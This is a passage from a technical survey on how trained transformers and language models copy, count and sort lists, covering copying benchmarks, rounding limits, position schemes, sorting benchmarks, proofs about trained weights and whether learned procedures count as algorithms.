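In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) ran the first clear test of this kind. They trained transformers with about 160 million weights to copy random strings of letters. The most accurate ones used Hard-ALiBi, a scheme in which some attention heads see only the last few tokens and the others see everything. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, these transformers copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

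An index loop could produce that result. To test this, the researchers took random strings and, in each one, copied a short sequence of letters over another part of the string, so that the same sequence occurred twice, usually with a different letter after it. Accuracy stayed about the same for repeated sequences of up to four letters and began to fall at five. The network's accuracy also matched that of a simple program that looks up the last five letters.

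The threshold is consistent with a five-letter lookup. If only four letters repeat, the letter before them usually differs, so the last five letters still have a single match. If five letters repeat, there are two matches, and the lookup has no basis for choosing between them.

Training on random strings rarely penalizes a network for copying by short lookups, so the network may not learn a better method. Jelassi and colleagues show that the chance of a repeated sequence of n letters in a random string of length L is less than L²/Dⁿ, where D is the size of the alphabet. For 300 letters from an alphabet of 26, this limit is about 20% for n = 4 and 0.8% for n = 5. A five-letter lookup therefore almost never fails on such strings, even though it isn't a correct way to copy.

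Jelassi and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. The models copied passages less accurately when the researchers shuffled the words. An index loop would copy shuffled text just as well, so the models must have relied partly on the text's meaning.

### Training data can favour content or position

The choice between the two methods depends partly on how repetitive the training data are. Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024), in *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, trained transformers to imitate ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that answers by copying parts of the user's input into templates. Given "It seems like you hate me", ELIZA copies "hate" into a question. In the experiments, the words to copy were random letters, and the researchers varied how often the same short sequences recurred.

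The network trained on the least repetitive data did well on similar data but much worse when sequences recurred, as expected of content lookup. The network trained on the most repetitive data did badly on varied text. The network trained on moderately repetitive data performed best across both kinds of text.

Friedman and colleagues then compared attention scores for two kinds of token: those in the wrong place but with the right text before them, and those in the right place but with different text before them. In networks trained on varied text, the first kind scored higher once at least three preceding tokens matched. Only the network trained on moderately repetitive data scored the second kind higher even when the longest stretch of text matched.

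All the networks were somewhat sensitive to content, so none had learned a pure index loop. The comparison does not show how much each kind of score matters for the output, because the researchers did not test how changing the scores affected copying.

### Repetition in current language models

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (June 2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. One task was to copy strings of two symbols. A program built each string by starting from 0 and repeatedly writing the current string, a random symbol and the current string again, which gives 0 1 0, then perhaps 0 1 0 0 0 1 0. The strings had between 128 and 4,095 symbols, far fewer than the models can take as input. All five models became less accurate as the strings grew, and they often copied well under half of the long ones exactly.

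Length alone could cause that decline, so the researchers also ran a test in which every string had 1,000 symbols. They filled each string by repeating a block of four to ten symbols, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. The three models tested, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus, did better with more flips, even though flips make a string less regular and probably harder for a person to copy. Flips help content lookup because each one makes the nearby text more distinctive, but they would make no difference to an index loop.

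Still, the models probably don't use content lookup alone. Two symbols can form only 32 different sequences of five, so a five-symbol lookup would almost immediately match more than one place in the string. By the formula above, even a random string of 100 symbols needs a lookup of about 20 symbols to keep the chance of a repeat below 1%. Wen and colleagues suggest that language models mix the two methods.

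They found signs of such a mixture in a small two-layer transformer that they trained to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. Some of its first-layer attention went to the markers around the input, which could help a token work out its position, and some followed the pattern typical of content lookup. When the network failed on a string of 100 symbols, its last layer attended to the right token but also to regularly spaced wrong tokens nearby. Nobody has checked the five large models in the same way, so the mixture remains a conjecture for them.

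In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler kind of repetition, long runs of one letter. They tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at two reasoning settings each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 with reasoning off. The strings had 30, 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 letters and came in three kinds: random letters, runs averaging about 100 letters, and a single letter throughout. Each model copied 50 strings of each kind at each length.

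The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but on repetitive strings they sometimes wrote far too many letters or stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned an empty answer for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings and 43 of the 250 strings with runs, but for none of the random ones. Losing track of position doesn't explain the empty answers very well, because every position in a single-letter string holds the correct first letter.

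When copying a string of 300 b's, a model can only go wrong in when it stops. Language models receive the string as tokens rather than separate letters. In one common vocabulary it becomes 75 copies of the token "bbbb", so the model has to count tokens and account for any leftover letters at the end.

Language models count unreliably. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured the counting capacity of 205 models without tools, which is roughly the length up to which their counts stay exactly right. Models released in 2026 had a median capacity of 56, although their median input limit was a million tokens. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that the version of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights counted short lists, of up to 20 items, without error. But it also reports that models struggle to find an item from its position in a list, which an index loop does at every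 step.

### Why a long run is hard to end

Guo and colleagues prove that some transformers cannot copy long runs correctly, however wide they are. The theorem covers transformers that use position only to adjust attention scores by distance, with an adjustment that stays constant beyond some point. This includes transformers with no position information and those with Hard-ALiBi if its windows are short enough.

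The proof depends on rounding. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and adds 1 repeatedly. The total reaches 100, but the next sum, 101, rounds back to 100, so the total stops growing. Softmax also adds up one contribution per token, and in a long run of b's most of these contributions are identical. After enough of them, another b leaves the sums unchanged, so the attention layer's output stays the same. The next layer then receives identical vectors from the later part of the run, and the same argument applies to it.

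Eventually the network's prediction no longer depends on how many b's it has written. Suppose this happens before the 299th b of a 300-letter copy. The network should write another b after 299 b's and the end marker after 300, but it makes the same prediction in both cases. It therefore either stops before finishing the copy or keeps writing b's until it runs out of room.

An index loop also stores its counter in a limited number of bits, but its additions are exact, so a 16-bit counter can represent 65,536 different lengths. A running count in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, stops at 256 because 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

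The theorem guarantees failure only for long runs. For a network without position information, the limit is the number of layers times 2 to the power of the number of bits. With six layers, that is 1,536 tokens for 8-bit numbers and 393,216 for 16-bit numbers. Rounding may cause problems in much shorter runs, as the bfloat16 example suggests, but the proof doesn't establish that. The proof also assumes that the computer adds the contributions from left to right and rounds after each one. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other ways of adding.

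### One error with several possible causes

Most current language models use *RoPE*, which rotates queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. The theorem doesn't cover RoPE, so it doesn't explain why these models write too many b's, even though it predicts the same mistake.

Content lookup also predicts it, because the text just before each position in a run of b's is the same. Blurred counting predicts it too, since the RASP program counts from attention weights that are almost the same for 300 items as for 301. Later training might also have taught a model to avoid repeating itself, which could explain some of the empty answers.

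We therefore can't tell from the overrun which of these procedures a model uses. The flipped-symbol test narrows the options a little, because its strings are not runs of one token, so the rounding argument doesn't directly apply to them. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) argues that failures on a similar task have more than one cause.

Errors are better evidence against a procedure than for one. The models in these tests did worse on repetitive strings than on random ones of the same length, which cannot happen with a pure index loop, so they were not using one. This conclusion applies only to the models and settings tested, and newer models may copy differently.

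### Keeping a place with remainders

Guo and colleagues also designed a two-layer transformer that can copy any string up to a chosen length and then stop. It identifies each position by its remainders after division by several small primes. With the primes 5 and 7, some positions look like this:

| Position | Remainder after dividing by 5 | Remainder after dividing by 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 |
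| 17 | 2 | 3 |
| 18 | 3 | 4 |
| 52 | 2 | 3 |

Among the positions from 1 to 35, only 17 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 and remainder 3 when divided by 7. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that each position up to the product of the primes, here 5 × 7 = 35, has its own pair of remainders. The pairs then repeat, so position 52 has the same remainders as position 17.

In the first layer, each token attends to the marker at the start of its own copy of the list, and the network records the token's distance from that marker as remainders after division by different primes. The second layer adds one to each remainder, returning to zero when it reaches the prime, and attends to the input token with the matching remainders.

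The network doesn't use the items themselves in its search. On the list 7, 7, 7, 7, for example, after writing three 7s it looks for position 4, with remainders 4 and 4, and copies the last 7. After writing four, it looks for position 5, with remainders 0 and 5, finds the end-of-input marker there, and stops.

The design works with imprecise numbers because its primes are small. Neighbouring positions are almost 28 degrees apart on a clock with 13 steps, but would be only 0.07 degrees apart on a single clock with 5,005 steps. Guo and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for every large enough maximum length, and the number of bits needed per value grows extremely slowly with that length.

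To see whether training finds such weights, they trained two-layer networks with clocks for 5, 7, 11 and 13, and compared them with six-layer networks that use standard position schemes. All of them trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of which contained long runs. Just below 2,000 letters, the average accuracy over three training runs was:

| Position scheme | Random letters | Runs of about 100 | One letter throughout |
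|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi (scores fall steadily with distance) | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal (vectors from a formula) | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Remainders | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hard-ALiBi did very well in the experiments of Jelassi and colleagues, but here it copies random letters perfectly and almost always fails on a single repeated letter. Scoring explains part of the difference between the two studies. Guo and colleagues require the network to stop at the right place, whereas Jelassi and colleagues count errors only up to the length of the original. The RoPE result is an average over training runs whose accuracy on repeated-letter strings varied widely.

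The networks with remainders also copied longer strings than any in their training. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, their average accuracy was 98.0% on random strings and above 99% on the other two kinds. Accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35% at 5,008 letters, the first length tested above 5,005, which is the product of the networks' four primes.

This is much better evidence for a mechanism than a general decline on long or repetitive strings, because the design implies the exact length at which copying should fail. Accuracy on strings of one repeated letter is also consistent with the mechanism. It fell less sharply in two of the three networks, to 73% and 91% at 5,008 letters, probably because confusing two positions in such a string causes an error only when one of them holds the end marker. The evidence would be stronger still if the limit moved in a network trained with different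 primes.

The design is close to an index loop because it steps through positions and ignores the items. Its limit also has a parallel in ordinary programs, whose counters return to zero when they run out of bits. Adding a clock for 17 would raise the limit from 5,005 to 85,085. But the proof applies to weights that the researchers constructed, not to those of the trained networks. At its worst length between the training length and the limit, one trained network copied only 44% of random strings.

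Wen and colleagues get a similar effect by giving each token a row and a column, with a new row after every line break. If the copy starts on a new line, each item is in almost the same column as its original, and the network needs to look back only one row, however long the list is. They trained language models with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text and then on copying strings made from two symbols. On strings roughly twice as long as any in the copying examples, the model with RoPE copied 26.8% correctly and the model with rows and columns copied all of them. The advantage largely disappears when another symbol replaces the line break, though the researchers also describe a version that learns where rows begin.

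### Scoring order and faithfulness separately

Sorting requires accurate copying as well as correct order. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) measures the two separately in language models. The benchmark has 1,440 lists of 2 to 256 items, including whole numbers, decimals, English words and random strings. Models are instructed to return only the sorted list.

Herbold gives each answer three scores between 0 and 1. The *validity score* is 1 if the output is a proper Python list, and less if it has flaws such as a missing bracket. The *sorting score* is 1 minus the average of the share of all pairs in the wrong order and the share of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. The *faithfulness score* is 1 minus the average of the number of missing items and the number of added items, each divided by the length of the input. The total is the validity score times the average of the other two.

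For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, some valid answers would score as follows:

| Output | Sorting | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 10, 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 10, 15 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| 4, 9, 15, 10 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The last three answers are wrong under a textbook specification, but the total score gives them partial credit. It deducts less for losing the 9 than for swapping two items. Even a total of 0.95 is therefore possible with a mistake in every list.

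Herbold tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025. These are their results on the basic tasks, which use whole numbers, decimals and English words without repeats:

| Model | Sorting | Faithfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.997 | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.954 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.978 | 0.888 | 0.964 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.998 | 0.912 | 0.895 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.992 | 0.904 | 0.869 |
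| Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) | 0.989 | 0.709 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion weights) | 0.823 | 0.694 | 0.679 |

Every model was better at putting items in order than at keeping them. Selection sort with a faulty comparison could put items in the wrong order, but it would keep them all because it only swaps them. The models' mistakes are more like those of the small sorter that put a 5 into a list of 9s.

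Longer lists make this worse. Herbold found no significant differences between the models for lists of up to eight items, but gaps began to appear at 16. Llama 3.1 did much worse at 256 items than at shorter lengths. For some models, the sorting score rose on longer lists while faithfulness fell sharply, because these models wrote ordered lists that had little to do with the input.

Some of the lists were already in order, so the model only had to copy them. Others contained every item twice. A search for strictly larger values would drop the second copy of each item and get a faithfulness score of 0.75 on those lists. GPT-4o averaged 0.998 over both kinds of list, so it cannot have used that search alone. Many other procedures would pass the same test, including a search that also counts copies.

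These models are no longer current, and the results are weak evidence of how well today's models sort ordinary lists. *SEPO* (2026), a paper on improving prompts automatically, is more recent but also tested an old model, an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Even with an improved prompt, the model alphabetized 79% of lists correctly when they had five words or fewer, and 31% when they had 16 or more. The paper attributes the drop to errors that build up word by word. If 79% is the accuracy for five words and mistakes are independent, the model places each word correctly about 95% of the time and should get about 47% of 16-word lists right. The measured 31% is lower, but it includes some lists longer than 16 words.

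The copying tests are more informative about models from 2026. A string of 300 b's is already in order, so sorting it means copying it. A model that can't copy the string in its answer probably can't sort it there either.

### Sorting in the answer, in writing or with a program

A language model can sort a list by writing the sorted list directly, with one forward pass per token as the small sorters do, by writing out reasoning first, or by calling a program. An accuracy figure means something different for each method.

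Written reasoning removes the fixed limit on steps, because a model can write down an intermediate list and continue from it. In principle, it could carry out selection sort this way, but it could lose an item each time it copies the list. A textbook algorithm's proof assumes that items stay the same between steps, which written steps don't guarantee. Rewriting a list of 256 items after each of the 255 rounds of selection sort means copying 65,280 items. If the model copied each item correctly 99.99% of the time, it would finish without a mistake only about 0.15% of the time. Merge sort would need only eight rewrites, or 2,048 items, and would succeed about 81% of the time.

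Herbold saw something like this in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The model often repeated the list many times to check it, and the list got worse with each repetition. The answers that Herbold could not read as lists came after the longest reasoning. In other cases, the model lost track of the task and looked for an equation that would generate the numbers, or explained how sorting works.

The other reasoning model, o3-mini, had the best overall score. Herbold gave it one list of 256 items from each task through the ChatGPT website, which shows a summary of the reasoning. For about half of the tasks, the summary only restated the problem, yet o3-mini sorted all of those lists correctly. So a reasoning model may still do most of its sorting while writing the answer. But the summary may leave out steps, so it is weak evidence about the procedure. When asked to sort number words such as "three"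 alphabetically, o3-mini often converted them to numbers and sorted the numbers instead.

When a model calls a sorting program, a textbook algorithm does the comparing and rearranging. In one of the sorting tasks in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), the model has to sort 86, 197, 199, 232, 66, 53, 234 and can use a sort function. If the model calls the function, a correct answer shows that it did so properly, and the result is as reliable as the program as long as the items reach it unchanged.

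That last condition can fail, because the model usually has to type the list into the call. Wen and colleagues tested a nearly identical step by asking the same five models to rewrite 200 to 500 measurements as a Python list. The values came from repeating signals such as waves, and the models made mistakes on many of the lists, especially the longer ones. A sorting program would sort any wrong items along with the rest. If the model passes the name of a file instead, the program reads the items directly from the file, so the model doesn't have to copy them.

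## Proofs about trained weights, and networks built to compare exactly

Language models call sorting programs that work on lists of any length. Selection sort is a simple example. Its proof relies on the invariant that the front of the list holds the smallest items in order, so each round must find the smallest item left. The inner loop marks the first unsorted item, then scans the rest and moves the mark whenever it reaches a smaller item. The marked item is therefore always the smallest one scanned so far, and at the end of the scan it is the smallest one left.

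This proof treats the list's length as a variable, n, so the same proof covers four items or a million. It assumes little about the items, mainly that if a is less than b and b is less than c, then a is less than c. A trained network has no program text to reason about, so a proof has to start from its weights, which differ from one training run to the next.

### Certifying the largest of four numbers

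In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a task much like selection sort's inner loop. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention layer with one head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. They trained each one on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible lists. The networks' average accuracy over all possible lists was 0.9992.

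All the networks learned much the same mechanism. In the query-key table, the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number the head is scoring. It rises by about 1.24 per unit, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. The output-value table then copies whatever gets the attention. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

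Each theorem states that a network's average accuracy is at least some figure. Its proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design with a record of that calculation for one network's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. A proof that selection sort works needs only a general argument, made once, whereas here the calculation has to be repeated for every network.

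### How knowing the mechanism shortens the proof

The simplest calculation runs the network on every list. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 operations, even for four numbers.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention adds up separate contributions. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the network should answer 15. Whether 15 beats a particular wrong answer depends on the sign of

sum of exp(sᵢ) × dᵢ over the four items

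where sᵢ is an item's attention score and dᵢ is the lead that 15 would have over the wrong answer if that item got all the attention. Leaving aside small effects of position, the terms for 10 and 4 don't affect each other. The sum for 10, 15, 4, 9 is therefore exactly halfway between the sums for 10, 15, 10, 9 and 4, 15, 4, 9. If 15 wins on both of those lists, it must win on the original one too.

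The calculation therefore only has to cover lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 262,144 combinations of these values, and tables computed in advance make each one quick to check. The calculation assumes the numbers are in the least favourable order. It counts a list as wrong whenever the model might fail on a related, simpler list, so the certified accuracy is lower than the real accuracy.

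Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by treating all numbers well below the largest as one group and assuming the worst case within it. This works fairly well because small numbers get so little attention.

| Proof | What it checks one by one | Operations | Certified average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Every list | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Using separate contributions | Largest, last and one other number | 2^25 (34 million) | 0.953 |
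| Also grouping small numbers | Pairs of numbers | 2^21 (2 million) | 0.70 |

When an effect depends strongly on one number and only weakly on another, the shortest proofs can keep the average effect and assume the worst case only for the small remainder. Without that step, the certified accuracy in the last row falls from 0.70 to 0.35.

These figures also test the explanation of the network. Anything the explanation leaves out lowers the bound, so this is a stricter test than recognizing a pattern in a picture of the weights. When short proofs replaced the query-key table with a single simple pattern, the bounds tended to be higher for networks whose tables were closer to that pattern.

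### Why small errors add up

The query-key table is a product of four matrices. Its main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a proof can treat the rest as a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix separately to avoid multiplying them. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof certified almost nothing.

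This is because a proof has to allow for the worst case. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but without knowing the signs we can guarantee only that it is at most 100. Later layers of a network can also magnify earlier errors, so the gap can grow with every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors mostly cancel. Selection sort doesn't have this problem because its comparisons and swaps are exact.

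### One length at a time

Each of these theorems concerns average accuracy on random lists of one length. Gross and colleagues trained new networks for lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers and repeated the calculation. The middle method in the table certified accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes, whereas an exhaustive check for 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations. But the real accuracy of the 20-number networks, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%, so the gap between real and certified accuracy is wider than for four numbers.

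An average of 95% would also be a weak guarantee for sorting. If each of the nine selections in a ten-item sort were right on at least 95.3% of lists, the whole sort would be guaranteed correct on only about 58% of lists, because the failures might all fall on different lists.

The proof also leaves a gap, because its general argument is about exact real numbers while the networks and the calculations use rounded ones. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap but did not do so themselves.

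Later work has extended the approach to other small networks, but not to large ones. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed explanation of networks that compute group operations, a kind of generalized arithmetic, gave better bounds without longer proofs. The main obstacle was having to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. The paper shows how to build proofs from *crosscoders*, tools that break a network's internal values into simpler features. For a language model with 33 million weights, the errors were small enough for a meaningful bound on one MLP layer, but not on the whole model.

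Other researchers use solvers, programs that search for a violation of a logical condition. Lee and colleagues, whose tasks include sorting, apply one to their extracted programs. Their best sorting program got every sampled test list right, but so did the counting program that failed on seven 4s. If the solver finds no error, this rules out errors only for the symbols and lengths it searched.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) uses a solver to check parts of networks that close quotation marks or match brackets. For networks the size of GPT-2, Somani first replaces attention heads with small programs and adjusts how the network uses their outputs. The resulting guarantee applies to this modified network, on a stated set of inputs.

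Properties that hold for any weights are much easier to prove. *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation* (2026) proves in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the output of one kind of attention step doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. The design alone guarantees this, just as the design of Bhalla and colleagues' swapping networks guarantees that they preserve items. Neither guarantee ensures that the network gives the right answer.

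### Three ways that soft attention fails

A designer can try to build more of the guarantee into the network's architecture. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) designs a layer to address three separate failures of ordinary attention on large inputs.

The first is the dispersion that Veličković and colleagues described. Mohsenvand isolates it with networks trained on a task from the card game SET, finding two cards on the table that complete a set with a given card. Networks trained on tables of 8 cards were right on 72.0% of tables of 364 cards. Accuracy rose to 99.8% when all the attention went to the highest score, with the weights unchanged.

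The second is *resolution*. Mohsenvand trained networks on the task that Veličković and colleagues used, naming the class of the highest-priority item in a set. The learned score rises with priority, but it also includes a small bonus or penalty for each class, of 2 to 6 thousandths of the priority range. This hardly matters among 16 items, but among 4,096 the top two priorities differ by only about 0.0002 on average, so the bonuses and penalties often decide the winner. They alone predict each network's accuracy with exact reading to within about half a point, which confirms that dispersion was only part of the problem.

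The third is *carried error*, which affects networks that run the same layer repeatedly. In depth-first search, the right answer's margin over the best wrong one was about 15 at the depths seen in training. Deeper in the search, the margin fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the network gave the wrong answer when it was negative.

### The best score and the number of ties

Mohsenvand's remedy for dispersion is to set the temperature to zero. Suppose three items have the scores 5, 5 and 3. At temperature T, the sum in softmax is

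exp(5/T) + exp(5/T) + exp(3/T) = exp(5/T) × (2 + exp(−2/T))

The bracket is 2.14 at T = 1 and 2.00005 at T = 0.2, and it approaches 2 as T approaches zero. In that limit, only the best score, 5, and the number of items that share it, 2, remain. The layer computes these two quantities directly.

Zero temperature alone doesn't help if the scores are slightly wrong, so the layer also compares the original numbers exactly. It counts the items that pass certain learned tests and passes on only whether one count is larger than another or equal to it. To keep errors from carrying over between repetitions, it rebuilds its internal state each time from the input and these yes-or-no results.

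Such tests are hard to train because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the output. The training program therefore uses the exact result of each test to compute the answer, but replaces each test with a smooth curve when calculating how to adjust the weights.

To find the highest-priority item, the layer counts how many items have higher priority than each one and chooses the item with the lowest count. This is the counting step of rank sort, done from the top down. Each of ten networks trained on sets of 5 to 16 items was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384, about a thousand times the largest training set.

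Mohsenvand also trained networks that compare priorities inside the layer but use a soft count. Together with the ordinary softmax networks, they show that neither remedy is enough alone. These are the results for 4,096 items:

| | Soft reading | Exact reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scores | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Exact comparisons | 42% | At least 99.95% |

The top row comes from Mohsenvand's own version of the softmax network, which did somewhat worse than the published 22.6%. When Mohsenvand switched the soft-count networks to exact reading without retraining them, they were right on at least 99.96% of sets. They had learned the right comparisons, but the soft count made the result imprecise.

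### Sorting without regard to the gaps

Mohsenvand also tested the design on CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms with training inputs of up to 16 items and test inputs of 64. For each of the four sorting tasks (insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort), three networks of the exact design sorted every test list correctly. They were trained only on final answers, so nothing in their training favored the steps of bubble sort over those of heapsort. The perfect test scores also do not prove that the networks would sort every list correctly.

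One theorem that does apply to these sorters is that replacing the input numbers with any others in the same relative order cannot change the answer, because the numbers enter the learned part only through comparisons. So a list with values 1 apart is no harder than a list with values 100 apart, as long as rounding doesn't make two values equal. Ordinary trained sorters lack this property, which is why large or small gaps can make them fail. Mohsenvand checked the theorem on 41 networks, for sorting and other tasks, and none of 5.3 million answers changed.

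The theorem guarantees only that a network treats lists with the same order in the same way, not that it learns to sort. For example, two networks of the exact design were trained on Quickselect, which finds the median of a list, using the benchmark's five training lengths. They scored 32% and 0% on the 64-item test because they had learned rules that failed even at lengths between those in training. Mohsenvand added the missing lengths and penalized errors after fewer repetitions during training. Five networks trained this way got every test input right.

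### Proofs for every size

The proofs that trained weights are correct at every size concern a different task. Mohsenvand placed a small exact layer beside a language model with fixed weights. The language model reads statements about who is whose parent, and the layer answers whether one person is another's ancestor. In a simpler version, the layer determines who is older from a chain of statements. After training on texts with up to 16 parent statements, the layers that used the larger models' readings answered every test question correctly on texts with up to 1,000. The 7-billion-weight language model alone was right on 44% of the longest texts, no better than guessing.

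These layers keep a few bits for each pair of mentions of people, and once a bit is on, it stays on. Each layer is therefore a finite table that a program can read from the weights and check completely.

The first check rules out a false yes. If Y is not a descendant of X, the people in the text fall into two groups. One contains X and all of X's descendants, and the other contains everyone else, including Y. Every such text, however long, maps onto one small template with these two kinds of people. After each repetition, any bit that is on for a pair in the text is also on for the matching pair in the template. This is a loop invariant, like the one for selection sort. So if the layer answers no on the template, it answers no on every such text.

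The second check shows that the layer finds every yes in time. The check looks for bits that turn on for a single link, and that turn on for a longer chain one repetition after they are on for both of its halves. A chain of L links then takes about log2(L) repetitions plus a small constant, so a chain of 1,000 links takes about ten more repetitions than a single link.

Of 28 trained layers, 23 learned the task, and the checks proved all 23 correct at every size. Lean has also verified the proofs for nine of them. The checks rejected the other five, including one that random tests would easily miss. That layer was wrong on only 4 of 3,000 random texts, but it could not finish any chain of four or more links in the number of repetitions allowed.

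The proofs assume that the statements contain no cycles, that the question names two different people and that the language model has read the text correctly. They don't cover sorting or the highest-priority task, although a similar argument for the highest-priority task looks short. In that task, the learned test depends only on the two items' classes and whether the rival has higher priority, which gives 200 cases for ten classes. Mohsenvand reports that all ten networks get every case right, so only the highest-priority item can have a count of zero, unless items tie for first place. All 91 errors in the tests were on sets with such a tie.

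### What the designer supplied

In all these cases, the designer built in much of what a textbook algorithm relies on. Mohsenvand's layer starts with an exact "less than", whole-number counts and a place to store the original values, whereas the sorters of Urdshals and Urdshals had to learn the order of 1,275 pairs of numbers. In the layers with proofs at every size, the tests are also restricted so that a bit that is on can only count towards a yes, and the answer can be yes only if some bit is on. Training still has to find which comparisons to make and how to combine them.

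The design also needs far more computation than a textbook sort. Its general form stores information about every pair of items and updates each pair through each possible third item, so the work in each repetition grows with n³. For 64 items, that is 262,144 combinations in each of 128 channels, or about 34 million per repetition, while selection sort makes 2,016 comparisons in total. The highest-priority task needs only pairs of items, but comparing each of 16,384 items with every other still takes about 268 million comparisons, while the inner loop of selection sort would need 16,383.

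## Whether "algorithm" is the right word for a learned procedure

Papers on trained sorters usually call the procedures they find algorithms, and Gatmiry and colleagues use the word in their title. The strict definition of an algorithm requires an argument that the procedure gives the right output for every allowed input of every length. Nobody has such an argument for any of the trained sorters, and several make mistakes. But other common definitions require less.

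### Knuth's five conditions

Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*, first published in 1968, lists five conditions. Here is how a small trained sorter, such as those of Qi and Zhong, does on each:

| Condition | Requirement | Trained sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Finiteness | The procedure stops after finitely many steps | Every forward pass stops; the loop that adds tokens needs a fixed output length, an end marker or an outside limit |
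| Definiteness | Every step is precisely specified | The weights specify every multiplication, though computers may round sums differently |
| Input | Inputs come from a specified set | Lists of tokens from the vocabulary, up to a maximum length |
| Output | The output has a specified relation to the input | Depends on the relation |
| Effectiveness | A person could carry out each step exactly with pencil and paper | Yes in principle, using rounded numbers, for about 15,000 weights |

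Knuth's output condition is difficult to apply because the result depends on which relation between input and output is specified. Every network meets the condition if the relation is "whatever these weights produce", but the sorter that put a 5 into a list of 9s fails it if the relation is "the same items in ascending order". The weights are therefore an algorithm in Knuth's sense, but not necessarily an algorithm for sorting.

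The researchers' description of the weights has the opposite problem. The fₖ formula meets all five conditions and correctly sorts any list of whole numbers, but the network only approximates it. So the claim that a network "runs a sorting algorithm" can confuse the weights the network runs with the formula that sorts correctly.

Yuri Gurevich's *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000) gives a more formal definition, in which an algorithm moves from state to state by a fixed rule. Each step reads and changes only a limited part of the state, however large the input. The rule can use the relations between the objects in a state, but it can't depend on which particular objects they are.

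For selection sort, 10, 15, 4, 9 and 20, 30, 1, 2 are the same problem, because the items are in the same relative order. A trained sorter treats them differently, because its scores depend on the numbers themselves. It can still meet Gurevich's conditions if its score tables count as part of the state. But then it is an algorithm for working with those tables, rather than for sorting anything that has an order. (One attention step also reads the whole list, so it has to count as many small steps or as a step of a parallel algorithm.)

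### The looser use in interpretability

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) defines an algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables connected by arrows, where each variable's value follows from the values of the variables that point to it. For next-larger-value search, the variables could be the list, the last output, and the smallest item above the last output. The model has to give the right answers for the task, but the definition has no requirement about list length.

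Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, are even more permissive. They accept anything that seems computational, from Turing machines to pseudocode, as long as one can describe it in terms of causes and effects. Sun and Toneva prefer the word "interpretation" for a description at a chosen level of detail. They found that if "algorithm" is defined without reference to such a level, there is no sensible way to say when two algorithms are equivalent.

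### What readers will expect

A reader told that a network has "learned a sorting algorithm" will probably expect more than a causal model. Trained sorters can't handle tokens they never saw in training, can make mistakes on lists well inside their permitted range, and are less reliable on gaps that were rare in training. The proofs of Gross and colleagues cover only average accuracy at one list length.

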